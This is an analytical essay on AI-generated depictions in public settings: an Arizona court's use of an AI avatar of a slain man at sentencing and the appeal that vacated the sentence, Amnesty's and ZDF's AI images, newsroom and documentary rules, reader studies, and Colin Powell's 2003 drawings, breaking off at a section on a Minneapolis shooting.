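Before sentencing in American courts, victims can give a victim impact statement about how the crime affected them emotionally, physically and financially. When the victim is dead, relatives speak as the victim's representatives. All fifty states and the federal courts allow these statements, and the Supreme Court approved them even in death penalty cases in *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), according to the law professor Paul Cassell's essay *Should a Killer’s Victim Be Able to “Speak” at a Sentencing*, reposted by Libertarian Guide. The rules of evidence are more relaxed at a sentencing than at a trial. In Arizona, victims can use any digital format for their statements, according to Jessica Gattuso, the family's lawyer.

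Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, therefore had the right to speak for him, and the appeal was about whether she could do so using an AI recreation of his face and voice.

### How the family made the video

Wales had struggled to write a statement of her own. Her lawyer had advised the family to "try to bring him to life", she says in The Washington Post's *Sister creates AI video of slain brother to address his killer* (2025). Her husband, Tim Wales, and his business partner had made videos of dead founders and chief executives for corporate clients. Martinson reports in *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* (2025) that they spent days on the project, using a mix of mainstream and proprietary AI tools to animate an edited photograph of Pelkey. Wales wrote the words, and the software supplied the movement and a version of Pelkey's voice.

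Her script first introduces the figure as "a version of Chris Pelkey recreated through AI" from his picture and voice profile. It later calls the video "a true representation" of who he was, in contrast to his portrayal in court. The figure then tells Horcasitas, "In another life, we probably could have been friends. I believe in forgiveness". The family also included real footage of Pelkey.

Wales told Martinson that she tried to leave out anything she did not know about her brother. She thought he would have said "I forgive you, dude", but she left that out of the script because she believed only he could choose to forgive the shooter. She also did not know how many years he would have wanted the shooter to serve, so the script does not ask for a specific sentence.

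Gattuso first saw the video the day before the hearing. She hesitated, having never heard of anything like it in an Arizona court, but decided the judge should see it. Nearly 50 people submitted written statements and ten spoke, while a slideshow showed Pelkey with his family, on a church mission and in the Army. Wales spoke last. She said she had often wondered what Pelkey would want to say to the court, then played the video, which lasted almost four minutes.

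### What the judge heard

Judge Todd Lang told the family, "I loved that AI." He said he felt it was genuine and that the victim's "obvious forgiveness of Mr. Horcasitas reflects the character I heard about today".

But in the script Pelkey says only that he believes in forgiveness. Wales deliberately did not have him forgive Horcasitas, yet that forgiveness was the detail Lang found most moving. Other viewers made the same mistake. In OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025), Gattuso calls the video "a message of forgiveness", and Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, writes that the avatar forgives the killer. It is natural to infer forgiveness when a likeness of the dead man speaks to the person who shot him, though some listeners would probably have done so even if Wales had read the words aloud.

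Lang's reason for thinking the forgiveness genuine was also weak. He had learned about Pelkey's character from relatives and friends, and Pelkey's sister had written the script to fit that character, so the script would have matched what Lang had heard whether or not Pelkey would have forgiven the man who shot him.

Lang evidently knew what the video was, so it would be unfair to conclude that it fooled him, but he did not keep this in mind throughout his reasoning. In the longer version of his remarks in PetaPixel's *Slain Man's AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025), he tells the family that "you allowed Chris to speak from his heart as you saw it", which acknowledges that he was hearing their view. Yet he went straight on to say of Pelkey, "I didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence". Critics of labels would predict this lapse.

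Lang then sentenced Horcasitas to 10.5 years for manslaughter. The statutory range was 7 to 21 years, and 10.5 was the presumptive, or standard, term. Lang could not go higher because prosecutors had not alleged any aggravating factors, the circumstances that justify a longer sentence. He said the sentence was "more than the State asked for." The appeals court's opinion gives the prosecution's request as nine years and the defence's as seven, according to Bot Mutiny's *Arizona Appeals Court Vacates Sentence* (2026), though some news reports put the prosecution's at nine and a half.

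### The appeals court's reasoning

Lamm filed a notice of appeal within hours. Because he had not objected to the video at the hearing, the appeals court reviewed it only for fundamental error. Under that standard, a defendant must show that a fundamental error occurred and, normally, that it harmed him, as the Arizona Court of Appeals (2025) explained in an unrelated assault case. The rule encourages lawyers to raise a problem while the trial judge can still fix it. Lamm has said that he had no basis for objecting because Arizona gives victims so much freedom over their statements. He did object that day to Tim Wales's statement, because Wales had evaded attempts to make him testify.

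The three appeals judges noted that no Arizona case had dealt with an AI-generated depiction of a victim at a sentencing. The closest precedent they discussed was *State v. Rose*, a 2013 Arizona Supreme Court case about the murder of a police officer. The sentencing evidence included photographs of the officer's children at his grave, which came close to being unfairly emotional. The judges held that the AI video "crossed that line". The photographs in *Rose* had captured a real moment in the children's lives, but the video "does not reflect actual events".

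*Rose* alone would not have settled the matter, because much of what relatives say at a sentencing does not record an event either. The judges objected mainly to how the video attributed the words. It presented thoughts "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister" as the victim's own, which erased what they called the "interpretive distance" between the family's beliefs about him and his own voice. If Wales had told Horcasitas that her brother would have wanted to be his friend, the judge would have heard a sister's claim about her brother, and could have considered how well she knew him and how much she wanted to believe it. When Pelkey's likeness says it, the sister making the claim is not visible.

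Horcasitas's lawyers had argued that the video carried "undue emotional weight", a phrase that Gault's headline attributes to the court. The judges did care about emotion, but they based their decision on the video's unreliability, as CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* also reports. If emotion had been the deciding factor, they might also have objected to the real footage of Pelkey, which could easily move a judge, but they held that it was permissible. Brown (2026), a lawyer's summary of the case titled *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*, also distinguishes genuine recordings from synthetic statements. Real footage shows something Pelkey actually did or said, so nobody has to take a relative's word for it.

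### "No disclaimer could cure that error"

For the question of labels, this is the most important sentence in the opinion, and it can mean two things.

On a narrow reading, the problem was that this particular script contradicted itself. The judges had just pointed to the line in which the figure calls the video a true representation of Pelkey. A disclosure that AI made the video can't do much good if the figure then says the video is accurate. The opening disclosure also covered only the picture and the voice. It didn't mention that Wales had written the words, although viewers could have guessed this from her introduction. A family could avoid both faults by dropping the claim of accuracy and keeping a caption on screen throughout, such as "Words written by Stacey Wales".

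Read broadly, the ruling bars any first-person avatar of a dead victim that speaks invented words, however good the caption. The passage about interpretive distance supports this reading, because any such avatar presents a relative's belief as the victim's own words. Brown seems to read the ruling this way, describing the fault as one of attribution that disclosure did not cure. The word "No" also supports the broad reading. That reading seems more likely, but a later court could limit the decision to its facts.

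A caption would probably have made little difference to Lang, who already knew that the family had written the words. The difficulty was keeping that in mind while watching a dead man's face speak. For the same reason, warning people before they watched a deepfake removed only part of its effect in experiments.

### The case for allowing the video

The prosecution and the family's lawyer both defended the video on appeal. According to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026), they argued that it was clearly credited to the victim's sister and was no different from any other video at a sentencing. Their strongest argument was that the video's origin was disclosed. Wales had introduced it in court herself, and nobody pretended that her brother had recorded it.

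They also argued that the content was true to him. Wales and Pelkey were close, and the script agreed with a statement Pelkey had written, which his brother read in court. That statement is their best evidence, because it did not depend on anyone's guess about what he would have thought. But it also reduces the need for the avatar, because the judge already had Pelkey's own words, read by someone who was visibly not him.

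The video was also played for a judge rather than a jury. Wales told Gault that "juries never saw this" and that the family made the video only after the guilty verdict. Judges are used to angry and tearful hearings. Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, told Martinson that he once had to break up a fight between a defendant and members of a family. Defendants can also answer a victim's statement. Three people spoke on Horcasitas's behalf and six sent letters.

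At a trial, however, a judge can watch a questionable video before the jury arrives and exclude it. At a sentencing, the judge who screens the video is also the person it might influence, and Lang could not have ruled on it without seeing it. But a judge explains his decision in open court. If a jury had reacted as Lang did, the appeals court would probably never have found out.

Renée Williams, who heads the National Center for Victims of Crime, said that victim impact statements are more about helping victims heal than about influencing the sentence. The video seems to have helped Wales's family. Her 14-year-old son thanked her for letting him hear from his uncle one last time. But Wales told Gault that she had wanted to sway the judge, as most people who address a judge before sentencing presumably do, and she saw nothing improper in it. She argued that families have two hours to convey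 a whole life to somebody who never knew the person, and should have every means of doing so.

She also compared AI video to photography, which she said took American courts about 15 years and five landmark cases to accept. The comparison is limited because courts accepted photographs as records of what was in front of the camera, which AI video is not. The appeals judges did accept the family's real footage by that standard.

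### The case against it

Horcasitas's lawyers argued that a lifelike recreation gave the statements undeserved authority and authenticity, since Pelkey never made them. Jennifer Sellitti, New Jersey's chief public defender, told Martinson that nobody can know what Pelkey thought of the man who shot him, because the shooting killed him. Even if he had always believed in forgiveness, violence can change people's convictions. Sellitti mentioned lifelong supporters of the death penalty who turned against it after a relative was murdered, and such a loss could just as easily have the opposite effect.

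Openness about authorship does not answer this objection. Neither does the family's sincerity, which nobody questioned.

The avatar also added a delivery that was not in Wales's script. Melanie Foote, of Kentucky's public defender agency, worries that generative AI may give the dead an inflection, a tone or facial expressions that were not theirs. The avatar had to address Horcasitas with some expression, and a gentle one could suggest forgiveness about as strongly as the words did. The collision video has to add a similar detail, because it must show the driver looking in some direction.

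Foote also raised the question of consent, since a person who dies in a crime has rarely agreed to let relatives use his face to make a speech. The concern is fair, and the victim, who has the strongest interest in objecting, no longer can. The same concern could apply to the slideshow, however.

Both women were thinking of later cases with less careful families. An avatar could beg for the harshest sentence. Relatives could have a language model write the speech from the victim's text messages and emails, which would make it harder to tell whose thoughts the court was hearing. Victims' advocates told Martinson that they too would draw the line at gory videos, or at ones that describe an event nobody witnessed. If the driver in the collision case were facing sentence, an avatar of the pedestrian describing how the driver looked down would cross that line, because it would be fiction about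 the fact in dispute.

Sellitti suggested that Wales could instead have told the court that her brother had believed in forgiveness, or that the avatar could have read something he had written. The first is plainly acceptable under the ruling. The second would remove the invented words but keep the invented delivery, and it is unclear which of those the judges would have considered more important.

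### Whether forgiveness lengthened the sentence

Oddly, the gentle message came before a manslaughter sentence a year and a half longer than the prosecution wanted. Lamm himself thought the message useful at the time. According to Futurism, he told Lang that he too believed the two men could have been friends in other circumstances.

The details of the sentence explain part of the oddity. The prosecution had asked for nine years for manslaughter, followed by a separate term for endangerment. Lang gave Horcasitas more than two years for endangerment but let the terms run concurrently. If the prosecution wanted a similar term for endangerment, its request came to more than 11 years, longer than the 10.5 Horcasitas received. The 10.5 years was also the standard term for manslaughter, and Lang had heard Pelkey's family demand the maximum.

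The video may still have counted against the defendant. Forgiveness makes a victim more admirable, and losing an admirable man can seem to call for a longer sentence. Lang said he felt like calling the victim Christopher, "as we've gotten to know him today". The defence had portrayed Pelkey as the aggressor at the trial, and the script directly addressed that portrayal. Lang was also struck that relatives who wanted the maximum sentence had played a message that did not include that request, which may have made him more sympathetic to them.

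Lamm argues that Lang must have treated the video as an aggravating factor without calling it one. Lang accepted three mitigating factors, including remorse and a clean record, and could not legally find any aggravating ones, so Lamm would have expected a sentence below the standard 10.5 years. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because a judge can accept mitigating factors and still think the standard term is right for a killing.

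The video may also have helped Horcasitas, for instance by making Lang more willing to let the two terms run at the same time. Nothing in Lang's reported remarks connects the two decisions.

The appeals judges conceded that they could not tell from the record exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but wrote that "there is no question it played a role". Wales disagrees, saying that Lang spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video once, and that a soundbite misrepresents him. The excerpts in the opinion, however, contain several references to it. A judge's praise for the video does not prove that it changed the length of the sentence. Mock jurors in the pizza van trial often said the simulations had an influence that did not show up in the verdicts, and there is no reason to think judges are much better at recognizing what influences them.

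The ruling probably doesn't need that proof. The judges concluded that Lang's use of the video had made the sentencing "fundamentally unfair" to Horcasitas, which is a finding about how Lang reached the sentence. If Lang relied on something unreliable, Horcasitas can fairly ask for a decision made without it, even if the sentence turns out the same. Measuring the avatar's effect would require giving many judges the same case file, then having half of them watch the avatar and the other half hear the sister read the same script.

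### The second sentencing

The conviction stands, and Lang is to resentence Horcasitas for manslaughter. The court had set no date by early October 2026. Prosecutors could have asked the Arizona Supreme Court to review the ruling, but no such request appears to be public.

Wales says that the family respects the decision. She plans to travel from New York to give her own statement again and, if necessary, to read her brother's script herself, which she believes is lawful. "Chris's sentiment does not change," she said. "The delivery method will." Sellitti would presumably still object to some of the lines, because a sister can't know them to be true. But the appeals court's concern about attribution would be much weaker, because everybody in the room would see and hear Wales speaking the whole time, whereas the video's disclosure came only in its opening seconds.

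Advance notice could prevent a similar incident elsewhere. Grimm told Martinson that he would have wanted to know about such a video before the hearing, so that the defence could review it and object. Arizona does not require victims to disclose their statements in advance. With a day's warning, Lamm might have objected, and Lang might have asked Wales to read the script instead of playing the video.

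The new hearing will come close to the comparison that the appeals court lacked, with the same judge, the same crime and many of the same words. But the result will be hard to interpret, because Lang has already seen the video and knows that three appeals judges thought he had relied on it unfairly. If he imposes 10.5 years again, the video may never have mattered, or it may still be affecting him. A shorter term could mean that the avatar had lengthened Horcasitas's original sentence, or only that Lang was being careful.

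## AI images in news, documentaries and human rights reports

The Arizona appeals court could order a new hearing without the avatar, but news organisations and campaigners can withdraw a picture only after the public has seen it. No judge or opposing lawyer looks at it first. Amnesty International published labelled AI-generated images in 2023 and withdrew them within days. The German public broadcaster ZDF showed an unlabelled AI-generated clip in February 2026, and over the following week it repeatedly changed its account of whether a label would have been enough.

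### Amnesty's pictures of the Colombian protests

In 2021 Colombians protested against tax rises in what became known as the National Strike. A UN report put the civilian death toll at 44, according to Deccan Herald's *Amnesty retracts AI-generated images of 2021 Colombian protests after backlash*. Amnesty's Norwegian account marked the second anniversary with a Twitter thread that included three AI-generated images, as CathNews' *Amnesty International uses AI generated images of Colombian human rights abuses* (2023) reports. One image, captioned "Why the Colombian police need comprehensive reform", showed Colombian police leading a protester away.

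Amnesty also shared the images on an Instagram account with more than a million followers. A small notice in the bottom-left corner read "Illustrations produced by artificial intelligence", according to Irish Legal News' *Amnesty criticised over use of AI-generated images*.

Amnesty avoided photographs to protect protesters. Many had covered their faces for fear of the security forces, and those who had not were still at risk of reprisals, according to an Amnesty statement quoted in USA Art News' *Amnesty International Faces Backlash From Photographers for Creating A.I.-Generated Images of Protestors*. Amnesty said it had consulted partner organisations in Colombia. Australian Photography's *Amnesty deletes AI images following global backlash* reports that Amnesty told Vice it meant the pictures to symbolise victims' fear of speaking out and had used the disclaimer "precisely to avoid misleading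 anyone".

Amnesty therefore did most of what supporters of labels ask for. The notice was accurate, labelled the pictures as illustrations and was part of the image, so it would normally remain when somebody shared the picture. The pictures were also recognizable as AI-generated because the faces had the distorted look typical of image generators at the time, as TechSpot pointed out.

The critics, who included photographers and human rights campaigners, mostly feared that the pictures would discredit people who document real abuses, rather than complaining of being fooled. Authoritarian governments already cast doubt on genuine footage, and an invented picture from a leading human rights organisation gives them an example to cite. A label can't prevent this, because an official who wants to dismiss a real video can use the label as proof that Amnesty uses AI.

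The caption also used the police picture to argue for police reform. That argument rests on what officers did in 2021, which an illustration of officers who did not exist can't show. In a courtroom, opposing counsel could have objected that Amnesty was offering an illustration as proof. The UN's count of the dead would have been a better argument under the same caption.

Amnesty removed the posts within days and apologised, according to Pontone (2023), in *Amnesty International Slammed Over AI Protest Images*.

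### A Sora clip on the German evening news

On Sunday 15 February 2026, ZDF's evening news programme *heute journal* reported on raids by ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, and the fear they were causing. As the narrator said "They take children away from their parents", viewers saw apparent ICE officers separating a mother from her children. The scene came from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and still carried its watermark. According to heise online's *ZDF: Report with fake AI video in "heute journal"*, the scene also had a made-up official crest and a generic uniform.

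Another clip in the report showed a police officer leading away a minor. The footage was real, but it came from Florida in 2022, after a teenager had threatened a school shooting, and had nothing to do with ICE.

ZDF had broadcast a longer version of the report two days earlier, with authentic pictures at the same point. It says that version was accurate, but has not explained why the report was changed.

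On Monday ZDF blamed a technical error, saying that the clip should have carried a label but lost it when staff transferred the report. A spokesperson told heise online that the report showed how both real and AI-generated images create a climate of fear, although the report never mentioned fakes. On Tuesday ZDF apologised and took the report off all its platforms, conceding that its rules did not allow the clip "without labeling and without context". That evening it told viewers that AI-generated pictures of people, events and political contexts were "not possible in the news sector". In *The AI images in the "heute journal" are a serious breach of taboo*, Briegleb takes this to mean that the clip would have been unacceptable even with a label.

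ZDF recalled its New York correspondent on Friday, again objecting that the clip had lacked journalistic justification and context, according to heise online's *ZDF recalls correspondent after AI fiasco*. ZDF added that the editors who approved the report should have noticed the clip.

The published rules fall between these positions. ZDF's *Guiding principles for the use of Generative AI* state that AI-generated images and videos are "generally not permitted in news reports", with exceptions "within strict limits, provided they are clearly labeled". A report about fake ICE videos would be an obvious candidate for an exception, because the clip would be the subject of the story. The February report used the clip to illustrate something else, and a label alone would not have changed that.

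A label would also have contradicted the narration, because viewers would have read that the scene was artificial while hearing a reporter say, in the present tense, that it was happening. The script for Pelkey's avatar had the same contradiction, since it disclosed that AI had made the avatar and then called it a true representation.

The clip already had a label of sorts, a Sora watermark on the screen, but neither the correspondent nor the editors who checked the report acted on it. If professionals can overlook or ignore such a mark, viewers watching the report once probably will too.

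The presenter also gave a kind of generic warning in her introduction, telling viewers that not all the videos of ICE operations circulating online were real, "but very many are". Like the generic warning in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, it did not help anyone identify the fake.

No rule about AI would have excluded the Florida clip, although it misled viewers in much the same way as the Sora scene. osna.fm's *Himmler Re‑elected as ZDF Director Amid AI‑Video Scandal, Vows Comprehensive Verification Overhaul* quotes Nathanael Liminski, a state media minister, who said that pictures without "authentic originals" should not appear in the news. His standard would have kept out the Sora scene but not the Florida clip, which has an authentic original.

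ZDF's reforms go beyond a rule on AI. The measures presented to its supervisory Television Council included AI training, better picture-verification skills, a changed approval process and a binding hierarchy of sources for outside material. In June, ZDF's *Bericht an die Landesparlamente der Staatsvertragsländer über die wirtschaftliche und finanzielle Lage* (2026), a regular report to Germany's state parliaments, described standard checks for images, video and social media material. It announced further changes but did not mention the February broadcast. ZDF had other reasons to tighten its checks. The Local's *German broadcaster recalls correspondent over AI-generated images* (2026) reports that in January the news agency AFP's fact-checkers found that a picture ZDF carried, supposedly of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro after US soldiers captured him, was AI-generated.

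### Newsroom and documentary rules

ZDF's near-ban is stricter than the minimum set by the Presserat, the German press's self-regulating council. The Presserat decided that its code needed no new articles on AI because editors are responsible for everything they publish, however it was made. But in *Redaktionen auch für KI-generierte Inhalte ethisch verantwortlich*, it requires newsrooms to label AI images as *Symbolbilder*, or symbolic images. German media have long used this term for pictures that illustrate a subject without documenting it, such as the stock photograph of computer code at the top of ZDF's page of AI rules.

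The Archival Producers Alliance, a group of researchers who find and check historical footage for films, first published its guidance for documentary makers in September 2024, as Keogan reports in *Documentary* magazine. One of the group's founders, Stephanie Jenkins, had discovered that producers were using AI to make false historical footage, images and artefacts with little or no disclosure, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Archival Producers Alliance*.

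| Rules from | Not allowed | Allowed with disclosure | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZDF | AI images and video in news reports, as a general rule | Exceptions within strict limits | Credibility of its reporting |
| Presserat | AI images without a marking | AI images marked as symbolic | Editors answer for all they publish |
| Archival Producers Alliance | Nothing outright | Any use that film-makers make clear to the audience | Viewers' trust and the historical record |

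In PBS's *Archival Producers Alliance Develops Guidelines for AI Use in Documentaries*, the Alliance's directors suggest telling the audience about generated material through means such as on-screen text, a watermark, narration or a statement at the start of the film. They also want openness within the production team. They say editors should put a temporary watermark on generated material so that nobody mistakes it for archive footage, and the team should keep a cue sheet recording the prompts, the software version, the date and where each item appears in the film.

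A cue sheet records almost exactly the information judges would lack when a lawyer offers a generated reconstruction. Film-makers, unlike lawyers, have no opponent who could use it against them. A cue sheet might also have helped ZDF establish within hours who had added the Sora clip and why.

The Alliance also worries that if one film presents generated footage as real, other films and websites may copy it and permanently confuse the historical record. A statement at the start of the film doesn't prevent this, because a ten-second excerpt won't include it. Of the Alliance's suggestions, only an on-screen watermark would stay with the excerpt, and ZDF's report shows the risk of relying on one.

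PBS, the American public broadcaster, applies its existing standards to AI and has given producers a memo explaining how. Its principle of transparency requires producers to let the audience judge whether a work is credible. Most major US networks had made no public commitments on AI when Nieman Lab looked into it.

News agencies have traditionally been very strict about altering photographs. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) lists photojournalists who lost work, or whose archives were withdrawn, over changes much smaller than inventing a scene. One removed a seemingly incidental object from a picture for the Associated Press, and others darkened the smoke of an explosion or combined photographs taken at different moments. An agency that treats darker smoke as a serious offence could hardly supply a fully generated street scene as news photography, even with a label. It also has little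 control over whether the newspapers that buy its pictures keep the caption.

The Centre for Freedom of the Media (CFOM) recommends that news images carry a label, but says a footnote is enough for an explanatory graphic. This seems sensible, because few people would mistake a diagram for a photograph, but it leaves open whether a newsroom should publish a labelled photorealistic image at all.

### Re-enactments and artists' impressions

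Long before AI, journalists and film-makers depicted events they had no pictures of. The US Society of Professional Journalists tells its members to label illustrations and re-enactments clearly. An AI-generated scene could be seen as a new way of making these. *A Rupture in Photojournalism Practices?*, based on interviews with 15 photo editors and photographers in Italy, likewise suggests that AI images could continue existing trends in illustration.

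Documentary purists have long criticised staged scenes, and according to Nieman Lab, re-enactment kept Errol Morris's *The Thin Blue Line* out of the 1988 Academy Awards race. The film investigates the killing of a Dallas police officer, and Morris restaged the shooting several times to match different accounts of it. Viewers who see incompatible versions of the same event can't easily mistake any of them for a record. This protects them better than a caption does, because the pictures themselves conflict. AI would make the technique cheap enough for an ordinary news report.

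An artist's impression still looks drawn after someone crops it, shares it or removes the caption. An AI image in the style of a drawing would have the same advantage, and Amnesty could have made one with the same software. Photorealism therefore seems to be a larger part of the problem than AI.

The Alliance's directors place generated images "on a continuum" with re-enactments, but see a greater risk in AI because it is so quick and cheap. Its speed and low cost affect accuracy as well as the number of images, because a researcher can check a director's choices of actors and costumes, whereas a generator fills in such details by default. The Alliance therefore asks film-makers to take as much care as they would with a traditional re-creation, which reduces the time saving that makes AI attractive.

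### How readers react to labelled images

Adena and colleagues' experiment with British news readers also measured whether an AI image harms the outlet that publishes it. All participants read a real article about protests in California from The Conversation, a news site that publishes articles by academics. The AI version of the article's photograph, made with OpenAI's DALL·E, copied the original's composition and lighting. Its label followed the site's house style, "AI-generated image (created using OpenAI's DALL·E)". Participants could then sign up for the site's newsletter.

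The image and the label made almost no difference to sign-ups, which were 36.5% for the genuine photograph without a credit and between 37.0% and 39.3% in the other three groups. Readers were very bad at telling the pictures apart. Among those who saw the genuine photograph, 47.2% thought it was AI-generated when it had no credit and 42.9% when it had one. For the unlabelled AI image, the figure was 45.8%. Only the AI label significantly improved recognition.

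People who thought the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up, even when it was authentic. Adena and colleagues conclude that belief in AI use damages an outlet's reputation. They may be right, but they randomly assigned the pictures, not people's beliefs about them, and asked about AI only after the sign-up decision. Readers who already disliked the site may have been quicker to suspect it of faking a photograph.

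In an online experiment with 1,171 people, Li and Lu (2026), in *Perceived Legitimacy Matters*, found that AI-generated news images reduced trust in the news organisation compared with real photographs, whatever the organisation said about them. Still, people responded better when the organisation said it had used AI to protect victims' privacy than when it said it was saving money or gave only a plain disclaimer.

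Amnesty had the best-received reason for using AI images but published only the plain disclaimer. A caption such as "We have not used photographs because protesters are still at risk" would probably have softened the reaction. It would not have answered the photographers' objection and, judging by Li and Lu's results, would still have reduced trust somewhat.

Both experiments measured what readers thought of the news organisation, so they can't show whether a labelled picture changed what anyone believed about the event. An experiment on social media posts, *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), comes closer to testing that. As LeeYouk summarises it, labels on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated by them. But the labels also made people more willing to believe false claims with human-made images and more sceptical of true claims with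 AI images. Other research on labelled posts has also found this scepticism about true claims.

The last effect would have been a problem for ZDF if it had labelled the Sora scene, because viewers might reasonably have assumed that every unlabelled clip, including the one from Florida, was what it appeared to be. A newsroom that labels AI images therefore has a duty to check the unlabelled ones more carefully.

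A label usually covers the whole frame, so LeeYouk's own prototype lets creators mark the parts of an image that AI changed and explain why. Viewers can choose to see those parts blurred. Applied to the collision video, it could leave the skid mark sharp and blur the driver's face. In a trial with 15 creators and 15 viewers, using pictures related to the US-Iran conflict, viewers became more aware of partial editing, but approving of the disclosure did not consistently make them trust the picture more.

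The records were also unreliable. One creator reported using "audio cleanup" on three posts that contained only images. The trial was small and did not test effects on belief, but marking individual details seems more promising than making a general label larger.

Publishers may gain more by warning readers about AI-generated images than by using them. In a field experiment described in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung showed some of its readers how hard it is to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones. Their trust in news, including the newspaper itself, fell slightly, but their daily visits rose by 2.5% immediately afterwards. After five months, about a third fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions. A plausible explanation is that people value reliable reporting more when they know how easily others can fake it, which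 is an argument for broadcasters to keep generated scenes out of their news.

### Sources at risk and events nobody filmed

Defenders of AI images mainly argue that they protect sources. Blurring a protester's face may not be enough, since clothes, a tattoo or the place can identify someone to police who were there. A generated image can show a person who doesn't exist, which is a real advantage over photographs for an organisation that works with people in danger.

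AI images can protect people's identities, but drawings protect them equally well. Photorealism adds the impression of having been there, which the label is meant to cancel. Amnesty could also have published protesters' anonymous accounts. Unlike a generated picture of an arrest, an anonymous account of one is evidence, and other people can test it against other accounts.

Film-makers have a stronger case for using AI images when no pictures exist. Cameras have recorded some people's lives far more than others', and the Alliance accepts that AI can portray people who are missing from history. But archives have not yet digitised most of their film and recordings, so the models learn from the same incomplete record. When a film-maker asks for a scene from a community that photographers ignored, the model has to fill it in from pictures of other people, and the result is likely to include stereotypes.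 The Alliance warns about both this bias and overcorrecting for it.

The best cases are probably those in which the person depicted can check the result. The Producers Guild of America (2025) describes a documentary by Haley Watson, who wanted her subject, Jaime, to read from old diaries. Jaime had since transitioned, and hormones had changed their voice. Watson considered using AI to recreate the earlier voice, and involved Jaime throughout. Jaime had written the words and could object if the delivery was wrong, whereas Pelkey could do neither. Watson would still need to tell the audience that the voice was AI-generated, because they would otherwise take it for a recording made at the time.

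## Pictures shown to the Security Council and the US Senate

People at a government briefing usually can't check a picture against their own memory, as Watson's subject could with the recreated voice, and the evidence behind it may be secret. In February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, showed the UN Security Council drawings of mobile biological weapons factories and told his audience that they were drawings. Investigators later found no evidence of the factories. In January 2026 Dick Durbin, a Democratic senator from Illinois, showed the US Senate a picture of a real killing that included some details invented by AI. He called it a photo, and his office said afterwards that staff had not realised it was altered.

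### Trucks that nobody had photographed

Powell wanted to convince the Security Council that Iraq was hiding banned weapons from UN inspectors. He supported some of his claims with satellite photographs and intercepted conversations between Iraqi officers, but he relied on informants for his claim that Iraq had biological weapons factories that moved around on trucks and rail cars.

Powell described four sources, according to the transcript published by the White House (2003). He said an Iraqi chemical engineer had supervised one of the factories and was there when an accident killed 12 technicians. He said a civil engineer had confirmed that transportable facilities moved on trailers, a third source had reported production systems on trailers and rail cars, and a major who had defected had described mobile research laboratories.

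As he showed the drawings, Powell said, "We have diagrammed what our sources reported." He called the informants' descriptions "highly detailed and extremely accurate" and said the drawings showed that "we know what the fermenters look like" and how the tanks, pumps and compressors fitted together. But the drawings could only show what the informants had said. In US evidence law terms, Powell introduced them as an illustrative aid and then used them as proof.

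Without the drawings, the claim consisted of witness accounts and estimates, such as that there were at least seven factories on perhaps 18 trucks. The drawings added a design with a fermenter in a particular place, which made it seem that an engineer had examined a factory, although no American had seen one.

The drawings also did not show that the evidence for them was uneven. By Powell's account, only one of the four informants, the chemical engineer, had worked inside a factory, and the major had reported laboratories. The drawings combined their accounts, so the Council could not tell which parts came from the man who claimed to have been there.

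Powell explained the lack of photographs by saying that the trucks looked ordinary and that Iraq could hide them in a garage or keep them moving along thousands of miles of road. This made the claim very hard to disprove, and it meant that a drawing of the inside was almost the only kind of picture he could have shown.

### What the inquiries found

The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in July 2004 on the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the intelligence agencies' joint assessment of Iraq's weapons. *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES* (Kerr, 2004) quotes the committee's finding that the main judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by" the underlying reports. The committee's conclusions on biological weapons, which OnTheIssues reproduces, add that the estimate did not explain the uncertainties behind its statement that Iraq had such weapons. Many of the doubts had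 therefore already been lost by the time Powell showed his drawings.

In 2005 the WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry, reported that the team that searched Iraq after the invasion had found no evidence of mobile biological weapons factories. The chemical engineer codenamed Curveball had made up his account. He was the dominant source for the biological weapons assessments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*. The CIA could not interview him until a year after the invasion, according to the newspaper's *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*.

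Some officials had doubts before the speech. One CIA officer recalled warning the agency's deputy director, John McLaughlin, that Curveball might be a fabricator, and phoning the director, George Tenet, about it at around midnight before Powell spoke. McLaughlin and Tenet told the commission that they did not recall the warnings. *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?*, published by Leading to War, a campaign site critical of the invasion, says that the Defense Intelligence Agency had declared one defector's information unreliable by May 2002.

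It is hard to say how much the drawings mattered. President Bush had already made the claim without them in his State of the Union address eight days earlier. The United Nations summary of the meeting records "first-hand descriptions" of at least seven factories, so the claim could spread in words alone. The Council never voted to authorise the invasion, which suggests that the presentation did not persuade enough members. The drawings were probably a minor cause of the error, which came mainly from trusting Curveball.

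The drawings may have continued to influence officials in Washington. The commission's report stated that analysts had replicated the mobile laboratories. *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006) reports that the arms control expert Milton Leitenberg looked into this and concluded that nobody had built a mock-up and that the drawings "were all that was ever prepared". If Leitenberg is right, an official inquiry into the failure credited analysts with a physical test when they had only made drawings.

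McLaughlin more modestly said that an independent laboratory had assessed the processes Curveball described as "workable engineering designs" (quoted in Leitenberg's paper on the Federation of American Scientists site). But a workable design shows only that somebody could have built such a factory. Similarly, a collision video consistent with the laws of physics shows only that the crash could have happened that way, and many other versions of the crash are also physically possible.

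### From a blurry frame to an enhanced picture

On 24 January 2026, federal immigration agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse, in Minneapolis. The Department of Homeland Security said he had approached officers with a handgun and that they had fired in self-defence. Its secretary, Kristi Noem, reportedly said he was "brandishing" the gun. Local authorities said agents had taken his legally registered gun before they shot him. What he had in his hand was therefore a key point in dispute.

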